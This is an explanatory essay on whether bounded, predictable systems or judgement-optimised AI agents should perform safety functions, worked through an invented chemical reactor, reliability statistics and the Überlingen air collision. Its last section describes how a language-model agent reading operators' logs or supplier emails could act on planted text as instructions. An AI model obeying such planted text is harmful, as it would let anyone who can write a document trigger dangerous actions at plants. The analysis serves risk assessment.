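# Bounded, predictable systems and judgement-optimised AI in safety-critical operations

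## Two kinds of system and the operations they control

A safety-critical operation is an activity in which a wrong or missing action can kill people or cause major damage, such as running a chemical plant, flying an airliner, or driving a car on a public road. Automatic systems already do part of the work in all of these, and many have a single fixed job within stated limits. For example, a switch that cuts the power to an overheating motor does nothing else, and an engineer can work out in advance what it will do. Developers train other systems to choose well in situations that nobody listed beforehand. Examples include a language-model agent (a language model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools or equipment) and a driving system that turns camera images straight into steering. Such a system may cope with events its designers never thought of, but nobody can list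 in advance everything it might do. People who run, license or insure dangerous operations increasingly have to decide which kind of system should do which job.

### A reactor and its control loop

In an invented chemical reactor, the reaction gives off heat, and cooling water carries it away to keep the contents at 80 °C. The contents must never reach 110 °C, because by then the reaction makes heat faster than any cooling could remove it. The cooling fails 0.2 times a year, or once in five years on average. A relief valve should then vent the vessel and let heat escape with the vapour, but it fails to open one time in 100. The plant also has an emergency quench, a tank of cold liquid that stops the reaction but ruins the batch.

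In normal operation, a control loop keeps the reactor vessel at 80 °C. According to *Control Loop*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), such a loop consists of sensors, a controller, actuators such as valves and motors, and the signals that pass between them. A thermometer in the reactor sends its reading to the controller, which compares it with the set point, 80 °C, and works out how far to open the cooling valve. The valve moves, the temperature changes, and the thermometer sends the next reading. Engineers often shorten this to sense, decide, act. The choice between the two kinds of system mostly concerns the decide step, which a person at a screen can also perform, but more slowly.

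In the *STPA Handbook*, a guide to a hazard analysis method called System Theoretic Process Analysis, Thomas defines a hazard roughly as a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are at their worst. A release of toxic gas from a plant may hurt nobody if the wind blows out to sea, but it is still a hazard, because the designers have some control over the release and none over the wind. Thomas warns against confusing hazards with their causes. For the reactor, the hazard is "contents at 110 °C or above", and a cooling failure is only one possible cause. Charging the vessel with the wrong ingredients could also overheat it while the cooling works perfectly, and a list that gave the hazard as "cooling failure" would miss that.

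A safety function is a task whose purpose is to prevent or limit a named harm. In an overview of its functional-safety standard, IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) describes a safety function by what has to happen and how reliably. Its example is a valve that should open within 2 seconds when the pressure in a vessel rises to 2.6 bar. An inspector can measure every term in that description. The relief valve on the reactor performs a similar safety function. Unlike the loop that holds 80 °C, it does nothing for years until it is needed. Safety engineers call such an occasion a demand, and the chance that the function does not work then is its probability of failure on demand, which is 0.01 for this valve. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, even a protection system with built-in self-checks has some probability of failure on demand. *Functional safety and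 IEC 61508* (2004), a basic guide to the standard, prefers removing the hazard through design to relying on safety functions. For the reactor, that might mean a gentler recipe.

The last basic term is the fallback, which is what a system does when it fails or leaves its operating domain, the stated conditions in which it is meant to work. The clearest definitions come from automated driving. In FAME's *Driving automation fallback* (2025), an entry in a taxonomy of automated mobility, either a person takes over the driving or the automated system brings the car to a "minimal risk condition", which the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) describes as basically the vehicle stopping. An older entry, FAME's *Dynamic driving task fallback* (2024), adds that driving and fallback are separate functions, so a system that can perform one may not be able to perform the other. Stopping is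 a much less attractive option in a chemical plant. According to *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026), it loses production and requires a shutdown and restart, so in practice the control room operator has to deal with the abnormal situation.

### Three definitions and four test cases

A bounded system is one whose designers have fixed and stated its inputs, permitted outputs and task in advance. A system is predictable when the people who depend on it can foresee what it will do in a given situation well enough to rely on it. Unlike boundedness, which is a property of the design, predictability also depends on the observer. For example, the engineer who tuned a controller may foresee actions that surprise its operator. Judgement-optimised AI is AI that developers have trained to make good decisions across open-ended situations,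 without a complete list of correct responses.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, gives an unusually direct account of the last of these in a post on the "constitution" that it uses in training. The company argues that models have to apply broad principles instead of mechanically following specific rules if they are to exercise good judgement in novel situations, because rules do badly in situations their writers did not anticipate. It grants that rules make a model's actions "more predictable, transparent, and testable", and it keeps a few for the highest stakes.

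People tend to confuse these definitions with older distinctions: whether a person wrote the system's rules or a computer learned them from data, whether the same input always gives the same output, and whether the system acts or only advises. Four cases show how the definitions differ from these distinctions.

| System | Bounded? | Predictable? | Rules | Same input, same output? | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
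| Temperature trip on a motor | Yes | Yes | Hand-written | Yes | Acts |
| Small collision-avoidance network | Yes | As far as proofs reach | Learned | Yes | Issues advisories |
| Network that labels camera images | In format only | No | Learned | Yes | Either |
| Language-model agent in a control room | No | No | Learned | Usually not | Advises |

The temperature trip comes from the IEC material that Omron's *What Is Functional Safety?* reproduces. A thermal sensor in the windings of an electric motor cuts the power before the motor can overheat. The device has one input, two possible outputs and one threshold, and anyone who knows the threshold knows what it will do at any temperature. The label "AI" is a poor guide to whether a system is bounded. Guidance for operators of critical infrastructure from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber-security agencies, defines AI broadly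 enough to include ladder logic (the wiring-diagram language technicians have long used to program industrial controllers) and one class of safety shutdown systems.

A better test of "learned" is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that *Reluplex* (2017), a paper on proving properties of neural networks, uses as its case study. Its developers first built it as a lookup table with seven inputs: the distance and bearing of the other aircraft, its heading, both aircraft's speeds, the time until the two lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The output is one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak (1.5 degrees a second) or strong (3 degrees a second) turn to the left or right. The table took over 2 GB of memory, which is a lot for certified avionics, so researchers trained neural networks to replace it, using less than 3 MB. The system selects one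 of 45 networks based on the previous advisory (five options) and the time to loss of vertical separation (nine steps). That network takes the other five quantities as inputs and scores each of the five advisories, and the system gives the advisory with the lowest score.

Replacing the table with networks changed how the numbers are produced, but the inputs, outputs and task are as fixed as before, so the system is still bounded, although it is now a learned one. Showing that it is predictable takes more work. Earlier certification methods ran 1.5 million simulated encounters, but *Reluplex* points out that this cannot rule out a bad advisory somewhere between the tested points, since the inputs vary continuously. However, because each input is a physical quantity, an engineer can specify a whole region ("the intruder is at least this far away and closing no faster than that") and try to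 prove what the network does throughout it. A bounded system can still be unsafe. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) found that an early set of these networks failed when the analysis covered the closed loop, in which the aircraft moves in response to successive advisories.

Suppose a network on a car receives a frame of 100 by 100 grey pixels and answers "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". It contains no randomness, so the same frame always gives the same answer. But with 256 shades of grey there are about 10 to the power of 24,000 possible frames, and nobody can say what the network will answer for the one that the camera takes tomorrow in sleet. Running the network on that frame will give the answer, but only once the frame exists, which is too late to protect a pedestrian from a wrong one. The number of possible frames is only part of the difficulty,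 because the collision-avoidance networks also have a continuous range of inputs. A proof can use an inequality such as "at least five kilometres away", but nobody has a formula in pixels for a person in a dark coat pushing a bicycle. So although the format of the inputs and outputs is fixed, the task has no statement exact enough to check the network against.

Determinism therefore makes a system's behaviour repeatable, which helps an investigator after an accident, but does not by itself make it predictable in advance. A system can also be predictable without being deterministic. A controller that starts pump A or pump B at random, to spread the wear, is predictable to an operator who needs one pump running. Engineers usually build randomness into language models' outputs, as CISA and ASD's ACSC note. Without that randomness, a language model would be repeatable, like the pedestrian network,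 but still far less predictable than the temperature trip.

The remaining case is a system that only gives advice. *NuHF Claw* (2026) proposes a language-model agent for digital nuclear control rooms that supports operators through their procedures while the operators keep the authority to act. The software that hosts the agent would check each recommendation against safety gates and a running estimate of the operator's mental state. Preventing the agent from operating the controls does not make its advice predictable. It can still produce any text, and a wrong recommendation can lead to a wrong action. The distinction between advising and acting is still appropriate for some purposes. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) excludes systems that only alert or warn the driver, on the grounds that they automate none of the driving.

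A real advantage of advisory designs is that a human may well catch an error in the advice before it affects the plant. The size of that advantage depends on how much time the human has. *From Detection to Action* (2026) proposes language-model agents for handling faults in process plants, partly because of alarm floods, in which many alarms go off in quick succession and overwhelm the operators. Advice would be most useful during these floods, but operators would also be least able to check it.

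Harm can also result when a system fails to give advice. Elektroniktidningen's *Ingen AI-agent upptäckte den felaktiga sensorn* ("No AI agent discovered the faulty sensor") reports a trial at RISE, a Swedish research institute, in which AI agents monitored a simulated timber kiln, diagnosed faults and could request actions within preset limits. When a moisture sensor slowly drifted, none of the models found the fault, no alarm went off, and the simulated timber was damaged. One fault in one simulator is weak evidence of how often agents miss such faults, but the trial does show that limiting an agent's actions doesn't protect against faults it fails to notice.

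### Designs in between, and both kinds in one plant

The temperature trip and the control-room agent are close to opposite ends of a range, and designers can move a system along it. Letting a language model choose only among five valve settings, for example, bounds its outputs but leaves its inputs and task open. Not all older industrial controllers are at the strict end either. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* describes the usual hierarchy, in which many plants run model predictive control above the basic loops. This method computes the next control moves from a mathematical model of the process, and it respects the plant's constraints only while that model remains valid.

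The Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia uses systems from each part of the range. According to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant*, Aramco and the automation company Yokogawa have put several AI agents in charge of the unit that strips acid gases out of the feed. The agents, which are not language models, were trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) in a detailed simulator of the plant before engineers introduced them to the real unit step by step. Yokogawa connected them to the existing control system and left intact the plant's safety functions and its interlocks, which automatically block dangerous combinations of actions. Preliminary results reported savings of 10 to 15 per cent in steam and amine, the absorbing chemical. These figures deserve some caution because they come through the trade press from a project that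 both companies want to advertise. The example is more useful for showing how a plant can use learned agents to improve efficiency while still relying on bounded functions to prevent harm.

For a long time most operators could avoid the question of whether to use AI. Harper, in *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications*, passed on advice from a specialists' mailing list in October 2000 for anyone who had to build AI into a safety-critical system immediately. The advice was to redesign the system without AI, to interlock the AI with conventional components if the customer refused, and to withdraw from the project if that was impossible. There are now many proposals for using AI in such systems. *OperAItor* (2026) offers an open-source framework for AI operator agents in process plants, and *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital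 Twin* (2026) proposes using language models in electricity grid control rooms. Chemical Processing's *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents* describes a commercial product under development whose agents are to "recommend or initiate corrective actions", with staff in control of critical decisions. Neural networks have already been proposed for aircraft collision avoidance in ACAS Xu, and automated driving systems are intended to do all of the driving. Official guidance is much more cautious, especially about language models and safety decisions, so an operator may get opposite advice from a vendor and a government.

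The owner of the invented reactor is considering a language-model agent for three jobs: supervising batches (deciding when to start, hold or end each one), diagnosing alarms (telling the operator which of thirty alarms is the cause and which are consequences), and perhaps triggering the emergency quench. Supervision and diagnosis are open-ended work that a person does at present, and nobody has a full list of right answers for either. The quench is a safety function that a thermometer with a threshold could trigger. The agent might detect trouble before the temperature moved, from a sluggish pump or an odd smell noted in the operator's log. It might also quench a healthy batch, or dismiss a reading that should have ended one.

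## Setting the safety target and counting the tests it requires

Whether an agent or a simple thermometer is good enough to trigger the reactor's emergency quench depends on how often the quench can be allowed to fail. That depends on the tolerable rate of accidents, which engineering cannot settle. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, call this rate a social and political issue because it depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. They note that people seem to accept deaths from cars more readily than deaths from aviation or rail, and they cite a judgement that the tolerable risk from autonomous vehicles is 100 times lower than from human drivers.

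### From an accident rate to a requirement on one function

Suppose the reactor's owner and the regulator agree on a tolerable rate of one accident (contents at 110 °C or above) in 100,000 years, or 0.00001 a year. The cooling fails 0.2 times a year and the relief valve then fails to open one time in 100, so both fail 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 times a year, or once in 500 years. The last defence is the trip, meaning whatever device detects the overheating and releases the quench. Dividing 0.00001 by 0.002 gives 0.005, so the trip may fail on at most one demand in 200.

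This figure depends on the rest of the plant as much as on the accident rate. Without the relief valve, the trip's allowance would shrink to 0.00005, which is 100 times stricter. The agent's other jobs can also tighten the allowance, even if the agent never operates the quench. If it supervised batches and its mistakes overheated the reactor as often as cooling failures do, demands would double and the trip's allowance would halve to 0.0025.

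The division is also valid only if the cooling, the valve and the trip fail independently. Sticky residue inside the vessel could insulate the walls from the cooling water, plug the relief line and coat the thermometer. If one cooling failure in 1,000 had a shared cause like this, accidents would happen 0.0002 times a year, 20 times the tolerable rate, even if the trip were otherwise perfect.

### The integrity levels and aviation's figure

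IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels by how often they may fail. The measure is the probability of failure on demand for a function that acts on demand, and the rate of dangerous failures per hour for one that works continuously, such as flight control. The table gives the band for each level and the amount of failure-free testing needed to show, with 95% confidence, that a function meets the most lenient figure in the band, as calculated in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015).

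| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Failure-free demands | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 30 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 (34 years) |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 300 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 3 million (342 years) |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 3,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 30 million (3,420 years) |
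| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 30,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 300 million (34,200 years) |

At 0.005, the reactor's trip falls in level 2. Without the relief valve it would be in level 4.

Civil aviation requires fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. This target is less strict than it may sound when applied to a whole fleet. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the example of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years. The target leaves about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in that fleet, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

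As they quote it, however, the figure excludes software faults. The certification guidance of the time gave no failure probability for software, on the grounds that no available method could estimate one with enough confidence, and set out good development practice instead. IEC 61508 is similar. According to Ladkin and Littlewood, software inherits the level of the safety function it serves, but the standard recommends development methods and doesn't require anyone to demonstrate the resulting reliability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard does recommend statistical testing, while recognising that it is difficult to demonstrate ultra-high reliability that way. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably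 not in every case, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

### How many tests without a failure

Let p be the trip's true probability of failure on demand, and suppose that testers put it through n separate overheating events. It passes each one with probability 1 − p, and all of them with probability (1 − p)^n. A trip with p = 0.005 would get through 100 tests without a failure 61% of the time, so a clean run of 100 is weak evidence that p is any lower. The testers need a run so long that a trip at the limit would rarely complete it. If "rarely" means 5% of the time, then (1 − p)^n = 0.05, and taking logarithms gives

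n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.005, this comes to 598 demands. For small p, the formula is close to 3/p, which explains the threes in the table. Raising the confidence to 99% changes the 3 to 4.6 and increases the trip's count to 919.

The figure of 598 tests assumes that the trip never fails during them. Even a trip that failed only once in 1,000 demands, five times better than required, would have a 45% chance of failing at least once in 598 tests. If the testers decide beforehand to allow one failure, they need about 950 tests. The tests also check only for failures to act, so a device that quenched every batch, whether or not it needed quenching, would pass.

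For a function that runs continuously, the chance of going t hours without a failure is e^(−λt), where λ is the failure rate per hour. If λ is one in a billion, that chance falls to 0.05 after about 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years. A thousand copies running day and night would take 342 years to accumulate those hours.

At the reactor, waiting for 598 real cooling failures would take about 3,000 years, so the testers have to simulate them. If each simulated overheating takes ten minutes, all 598 take about 100 hours, which is feasible. Testers have no comparable shortcut for a flight control system that makes decisions many times a second throughout the flight.

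Testing alone can therefore support modest targets but not the strictest ones, whether a program is hand-written or trained. At one failure in a billion hours, a bounded system has an advantage only if other evidence, such as a mathematical proof, supports it. So whether testing can show that judgement-optimised AI is safe enough depends on the failure rate the job allows, and anyone who argues that it can't should state that rate.

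### What has to hold for the count to mean anything

Ladkin and Littlewood see significant obstacles to relying on tests alone from level 2 upwards, a range that includes the reactor's trip. A few hundred tests are not hard to run, so the difficulty at level 2 must be mostly in meeting the conditions the formula assumes.

The demands must be independent, meaning that how the system handles one doesn't affect how it handles the next. Many protection systems satisfy this because they return to the same starting state after each event, but restarting a system does not guarantee it. Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of Linux, which leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up to seed its random-number generator, so some data from the previous run survives. A language-model agent that keeps a running log has a similar problem. The testers could clear the log before each test, but then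 the operators would have to clear it in service too, and would lose the notes about odd smells that made the agent attractive. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) cites earlier work which found that small departures from independence can change the results significantly.

The test demands also have to be representative of those the system will meet in service. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the two distributions of demands must be identical. They give the example of software with a hidden maintenance mode, which one unusual combination of inputs switches on and which stops the software doing its critical job. If that combination never occurred in the old application but occasionally occurs in the new one, a long record without failures in the old application can't be used to predict failures in the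 new one. They also describe software that soon stopped working properly when assessors switched on a satellite-positioning jammer, although its developers had assured them that it did not depend on satellite positioning at all. This condition is especially hard to meet for judgement-optimised AI, because nobody can draw a representative sample of the unlisted events it is meant to handle.

The system tested must also be the same as the system in service. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this can make the system. Updating an agent's language model or editing its instructions could do the same, so the cautious response is to restart the test count. The owner can do this after every update if the target requires 598 tests, but not if it requires 3 billion hours of testing.

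Finally, the testers have to recognise every failure. That is easy for the trip, which either releases the quench in time or does not. It is much harder for the diagnosis of thirty alarms, because someone must already know which alarm was the cause. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a later review of their own paper, that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, but they add that the doubt is then about the test equipment and the "oracle", the means of deciding whether each answer was right.

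### The two papers of 1993

The standard statement of the problem comes from two 1993 papers, one by Littlewood and Strigini and the other by two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure over a ten-hour flight, and looked for ways around the impossibly long testing this target requires. The expected wait for a single failure is about 1.1 million years with one copy on test, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies.

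One way around the testing requirement might be to extrapolate from debugging, using a statistical model to project how the failure rate falls as programmers remove faults. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which the probability that a program would fail on a given input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. To reach the target, the trend would have to continue through 23 repairs, and just finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that returns diminish because faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving those that rarely cause failures.

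Redundancy looks more promising, but its benefit depends on whether the redundant versions fail independently. If three teams write separate versions of a program and the system takes a majority vote, two versions have to fail on the same input to cause harm. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, this would happen about three times in a trillion runs. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that this is partly because some inputs are harder than others, so different teams make mistakes in the same places. Joint failures can also be too rare for testing to detect. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it, even though that is 1,000 times the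 rate independence predicts for versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours.

Butler and Finelli found one exception that matters for the reactor. Testing could show that a system meets even the strictest targets if the system rarely has to decide anything and testers can run it much faster than real time. At a tenth of a second per test, a system that takes one input a month would need only 16 days of testing. They did not think this helped much, because systems that receive inputs rarely usually take longer to process each one. A language-model agent, for example, might take ten minutes per simulated event, and the same number of tests would then take about 260 years.

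Littlewood and Strigini approached the same difficulty through prior belief. On their analysis, an observer who knows only that a program has run for some number of hours without failing should give it an even chance of running for the same number again. The observer would therefore have to watch a billion hours without failure to give the program an even chance of surviving a billion more. In their example, the requirement is an even chance of surviving a million hours, and the tests last 1,000. An observer who believes after the tests that the program meets this requirement must already have given it a 46% chance of surviving that long, so the tests add only four percentage points. A good record for the development method also helps only a little, because even after ten successful products in a row, their formula leaves a one in twelve chance that the next will fall short.

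They concluded that no method existed for validating ultra-high dependability in systems that rely on complex software, and advised designing plants that do not require such dependability. For example, guidelines for the British nuclear industry barred designers from assuming a failure probability lower than 0.0001 for safety-critical software, so they had to add separate protection. The reactor's relief valve provides such protection if the trip fails.

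In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini say that the lowest failure probability anyone can show depends on the system and the evidence available. They reject the common reading of the 1993 argument as setting a fixed limit of about 0.0001. They also find that some requirements had grown stricter without better means of checking them. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear station needed a failure probability of one in 10 million, whereas the one proposed for a newer reactor design needed one in a billion.

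Aviation has done rather well without such demonstrations. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that a system met its specification. They attribute the accidents to wrong requirements, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the designers did not deal properly with a fault in a single sensor. This is good evidence that careful engineering can achieve more safety than anyone can show by testing before service. The evidence doesn't transfer easily to judgement-optimised AI, because it comes from systems that engineers understand in detail. For machine-learned components, Bloomfield and Rushby say assessors have to fall back on testing from the outside, which gives very low confidence.

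### How far prior belief can cut the count

The most developed reply to the 1993 papers is conservative Bayesian inference, which tries to use prior belief honestly and goes back to work such as *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011). The 95% in the zero-failure formula means that a trip at the limit would fail the test 95% of the time, not that this trip has a 95% chance of being good enough. To get a probability about this particular trip, an assessor has to say how likely it was to be good before the tests, and few assessors can defend a complete answer. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial one. The assessor states the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the least favourable conclusion consistent with them. In one version, set out in *The Unnecessity of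 Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), the result is the lowest possible probability that the system meets its target after n demands without a failure.

In the simplest case, the assessor has a degree of belief θ that the trip contains no faults at all, and no view on how bad it is otherwise. The least favourable assumption is then that a faulty trip is only just worse than the limit p, since such a trip has the best chance of slipping through the tests. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the trip meets its target after n clean tests is at least

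θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n)

Setting this to 0.95 gives the number of tests required. The table compares the results with those from the zero-failure formula for the reactor trip and the aviation target.

| Belief that the system has no faults | Tests for the trip (p = 0.005) | Test time at one failure in a billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-failure formula, no belief stated | 598 | 342,000 years |
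| 90% | 150 | 85,000 years |
| 50% | 588 | 336,000 years |
| 10% | 1,026 | 587,000 years |

An assessor who is already 90% sure that the system meets the target can cut the number of tests to a quarter. One who is 50% sure saves almost nothing, and one who is 10% sure needs more tests than the standard formula requires. These proportions are the same at every target, so the method can shorten a test that is already feasible, but 342,000 years of testing would remain infeasible. At 95% prior belief, the number of tests drops to zero, but the conclusion then rests entirely on that belief, which the assessor has to justify some other way.

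The assessor must also believe that the trip may be much better than its target. Being 90% sure only that it meets the target does not help, because in the worst case a good trip fails at a rate of 0.005 and a bad one at slightly more, and no number of tests can distinguish them. Being 50% sure that the trip fails less than once in 10,000 demands is almost as useful as being 50% sure that it has no faults, since it requires 600 tests instead of 588. When the target is one failure in a billion hours, however, being much better than the target is practically the same as having no faults.

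Salako and Muhammad show how much caution can increase the number of tests required. In their example, an assessor considers every failure probability from 0 to 1 equally likely and wants to be about 99% sure that the next 46 demands will all succeed. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires 4,602 demands without a failure. If the assessor commits to only a few broad features of that belief and assumes the worst about the rest, the number can rise to 46,861. If the assessor states only a probability that the system has no faults, a single failure rules out that possibility, and the worst-case probability of future success falls to zero. Assessors can avoid this only if they also have evidence that the system is very reliable even when it is not perfect.

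*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies the method to self-driving cars, where the required test mileage is calculated in the same way, and combines road experience with evidence from design and verification. The reactor's two candidates differ in the quality of that other evidence. A thermometer trip is simple enough that an engineer who has checked every part of it can reasonably claim a good chance that its design has no faults. The same claim about the agent would be hard to take seriously. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report, acknowledges that it is difficult to explain why machine-learned functions behave as they do or to guarantee their performance. An assessor who gave the agent a 1% chance of being faultless would need 1,505 clean tests for the trip's target, or about 250 hours of simulated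 events. That is still practical, so the number of tests does not rule the agent out at level 2. It would be harder to show that the simulated events were representative of real ones.

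## Arguments for constraining AI in critical functions, and the replies

The number of tests required does not rule out using the language-model agent to trigger the reactor's quench, but six other arguments for using simple, fixed systems in such jobs come up repeatedly. They concern what happens when AI fails and how it works with the people and machines around it. They vary considerably in strength, and several also count against human operators or bounded systems.

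### Errors that leave no second chance

When even the first accident is unacceptable, a system can't be made safe by learning from accidents, as many technologies were. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe three ways to make a system dependable: avoiding faults, catching errors before they cause a failure, and recovering from failures and adapting. Avoiding faults requires a thorough understanding of how the system works, which they consider infeasible for AI at present. Recovering and adapting suits new technologies when some failures are acceptable, but they say it is not directly applicable when the harm is irreversible. If they are right on both points, AI can only perform a function whose failure would cause irreversible harm if something else catches its errors.

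How much this rules out depends on how often a failure leads directly to the harm. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using near misses as early warnings, which would work when another safeguard usually prevents the harm, as in the reactor. If the trip fails during a cooling failure, the relief valve still prevents the accident 99 times in 100, so the owner should see about 99 near misses for each accident. Suppose that 50 such plants use the same agent as their trip, and that it fails on one demand in ten, 20 times the rate the target allows. Together, the plants would have about one near miss a year and one accident a century, so their owners would very probably discover the problem before it hurt anyone.

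Experience is much less useful for detecting smaller shortfalls. Across all 50 plants, an agent that just met the target would produce one near miss in 20 years, and an agent twice as bad would produce one in ten, so it would take many decades to tell them apart. Without the relief valve, every failure of the trip during a cooling failure would be an accident. The argument is therefore strongest for a last line of defence, and for operations in which any serious accident is intolerable. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Williams warns that failures in nuclear weapons systems could be catastrophic and that governments have only a limited understanding of the risks AI may add.

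### Other people have to anticipate the system

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried the Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which coordinates its advice between aircraft so that if one crew is advised to climb, the other is advised to descend. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's study of the accident, gives a timeline of the final minute. The controller in Zurich, who was alone on duty and moving between two screens, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS advised the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

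The Boeing's crew followed the system's advice to descend. On the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that the system's advice was to climb, but the commander answered that the controller was guiding them down, and the aircraft kept descending. The Boeing's crew reported their descent by radio while the controller was busy at his other screen. The two aircraft collided 36 seconds after the system's first advice, and all 71 people on board died.

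Both crews followed their training. The Tupolev's operations manual treated the controller's instructions as the most important tool and TCAS as an additional instrument, while the Boeing's operator trained its crews to follow TCAS. TCAS's designers had assumed that no crew would manoeuvre against its advice. The controller's instruction would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing had stayed level, and the TCAS advice would have separated them if both crews had followed it. They collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS. The German investigators recommended that TCAS advice take priority over controllers' instructions. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, made an exception only for fundamentals such as avoiding the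 ground. According to Code7700, a reference site for pilots, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) now agrees.

One argument for predictable systems applies when several parties share an operation. Whether one party's action is safe then depends on what the others do, and there may be no time to ask. A judgement-optimised system chooses whatever seems best in the circumstances, so the other parties may not be able to foresee its choice, even if that choice would have been excellent had the system been acting alone.

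However, Überlingen did not involve AI. TCAS was a bounded system that worked as designed, and the two crews were following incompatible rules. An AI pilot that always followed the TCAS advice would have been easier for the other aircraft to anticipate than the Tupolev's crew were. The accident is therefore good evidence for fixed conventions wherever several parties have to act together, but little evidence about how each party should make its other decisions. At the reactor, an operator who sees the temperature climbing has to know whether the quench will release by itself, but not which batch the agent will start next.

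The case also shows that near misses help only if someone acts on them in time. In January 2001, a Boeing 747 near Yaizu in Japan descended on a controller's mistaken instruction, against TCAS advice to climb, while a DC-10 descended on the advice of its own TCAS. The aircraft missed each other, but the 747's last-second manoeuvre seriously injured nine people. Nearly a year and a half later, a few weeks after the Überlingen collision, the Japanese authorities sent ICAO recommendations about always following TCAS advice, according to the FAA.

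### Copies that fail together

Two copies of the same model have the same training and therefore the same blind spots. Suppose the agent misses one overheating event in 100, and the owner adds a second copy as a check. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss only one event in 10,000. But if the second copy also misses nine of every ten events that the first misses, both miss nine events in 1,000, which still exceeds the quench's limit of five. Even the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment tended to fail together, so it is not safe to assume that identical copies will fail independently.

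An operator who misunderstands an alarm endangers one reactor, but an update that gives an AI agent the same misunderstanding endangers every reactor that uses the agent. If operators and the agent have the same average error rate, they will cause the same number of accidents in the long run, but more of the agent's accidents may happen at once. For example, if a regional power cut stopped the cooling at ten plants, ten operators would be unlikely to all make the same mistake, while ten copies of one model might. Emergency services that can cope with one toxic release may not be able to cope with ten at the same time.

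There is little evidence on how often language models fail together in plant operation. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a medical study of one model grading another's answers, mentions correlated errors only as a risk. The argument also applies to mass-produced bounded devices, since a design mistake in one temperature trip is present in every unit of the same design. Human operators are not fully independent either, because any crew that had learned from the Tupolev's manual might have descended as well.

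Using the same system everywhere means that one correction can fix every copy, whereas retraining thousands of operators is slow. Owners can also reduce the risk of shared failures by making the backup a different kind of device. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend diverse components and several layers of defence for this reason. The possibility of shared failures is therefore a good reason not to rely on a second copy of the agent as the backup, but a much weaker reason not to use the agent at all.

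### Manipulation and exceeding authority

A thermometer responds only to temperature. A language model receives its instructions and the documents it reads as the same kind of input, so it may act on a sentence in a maintenance note or a supplier's email as if it were an instruction. Signs or patterns placed in front of a camera can similarly mislead a system that interprets images. If the reactor's agent reads the operators' log and can trigger the quench, anyone who can write in the log may be able to affect the quench.

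Saboteurs can also fool simpler systems, for example by cooling the thermometer, and can deceive a human operator over the telephone. But a saboteur has to reach the reactor to cool the thermometer, while the writer of a misleading document can be anywhere and could target every plant that receives it. The owner could stop the agent from reading free text, but it would then miss the early warnings in the operators' log.

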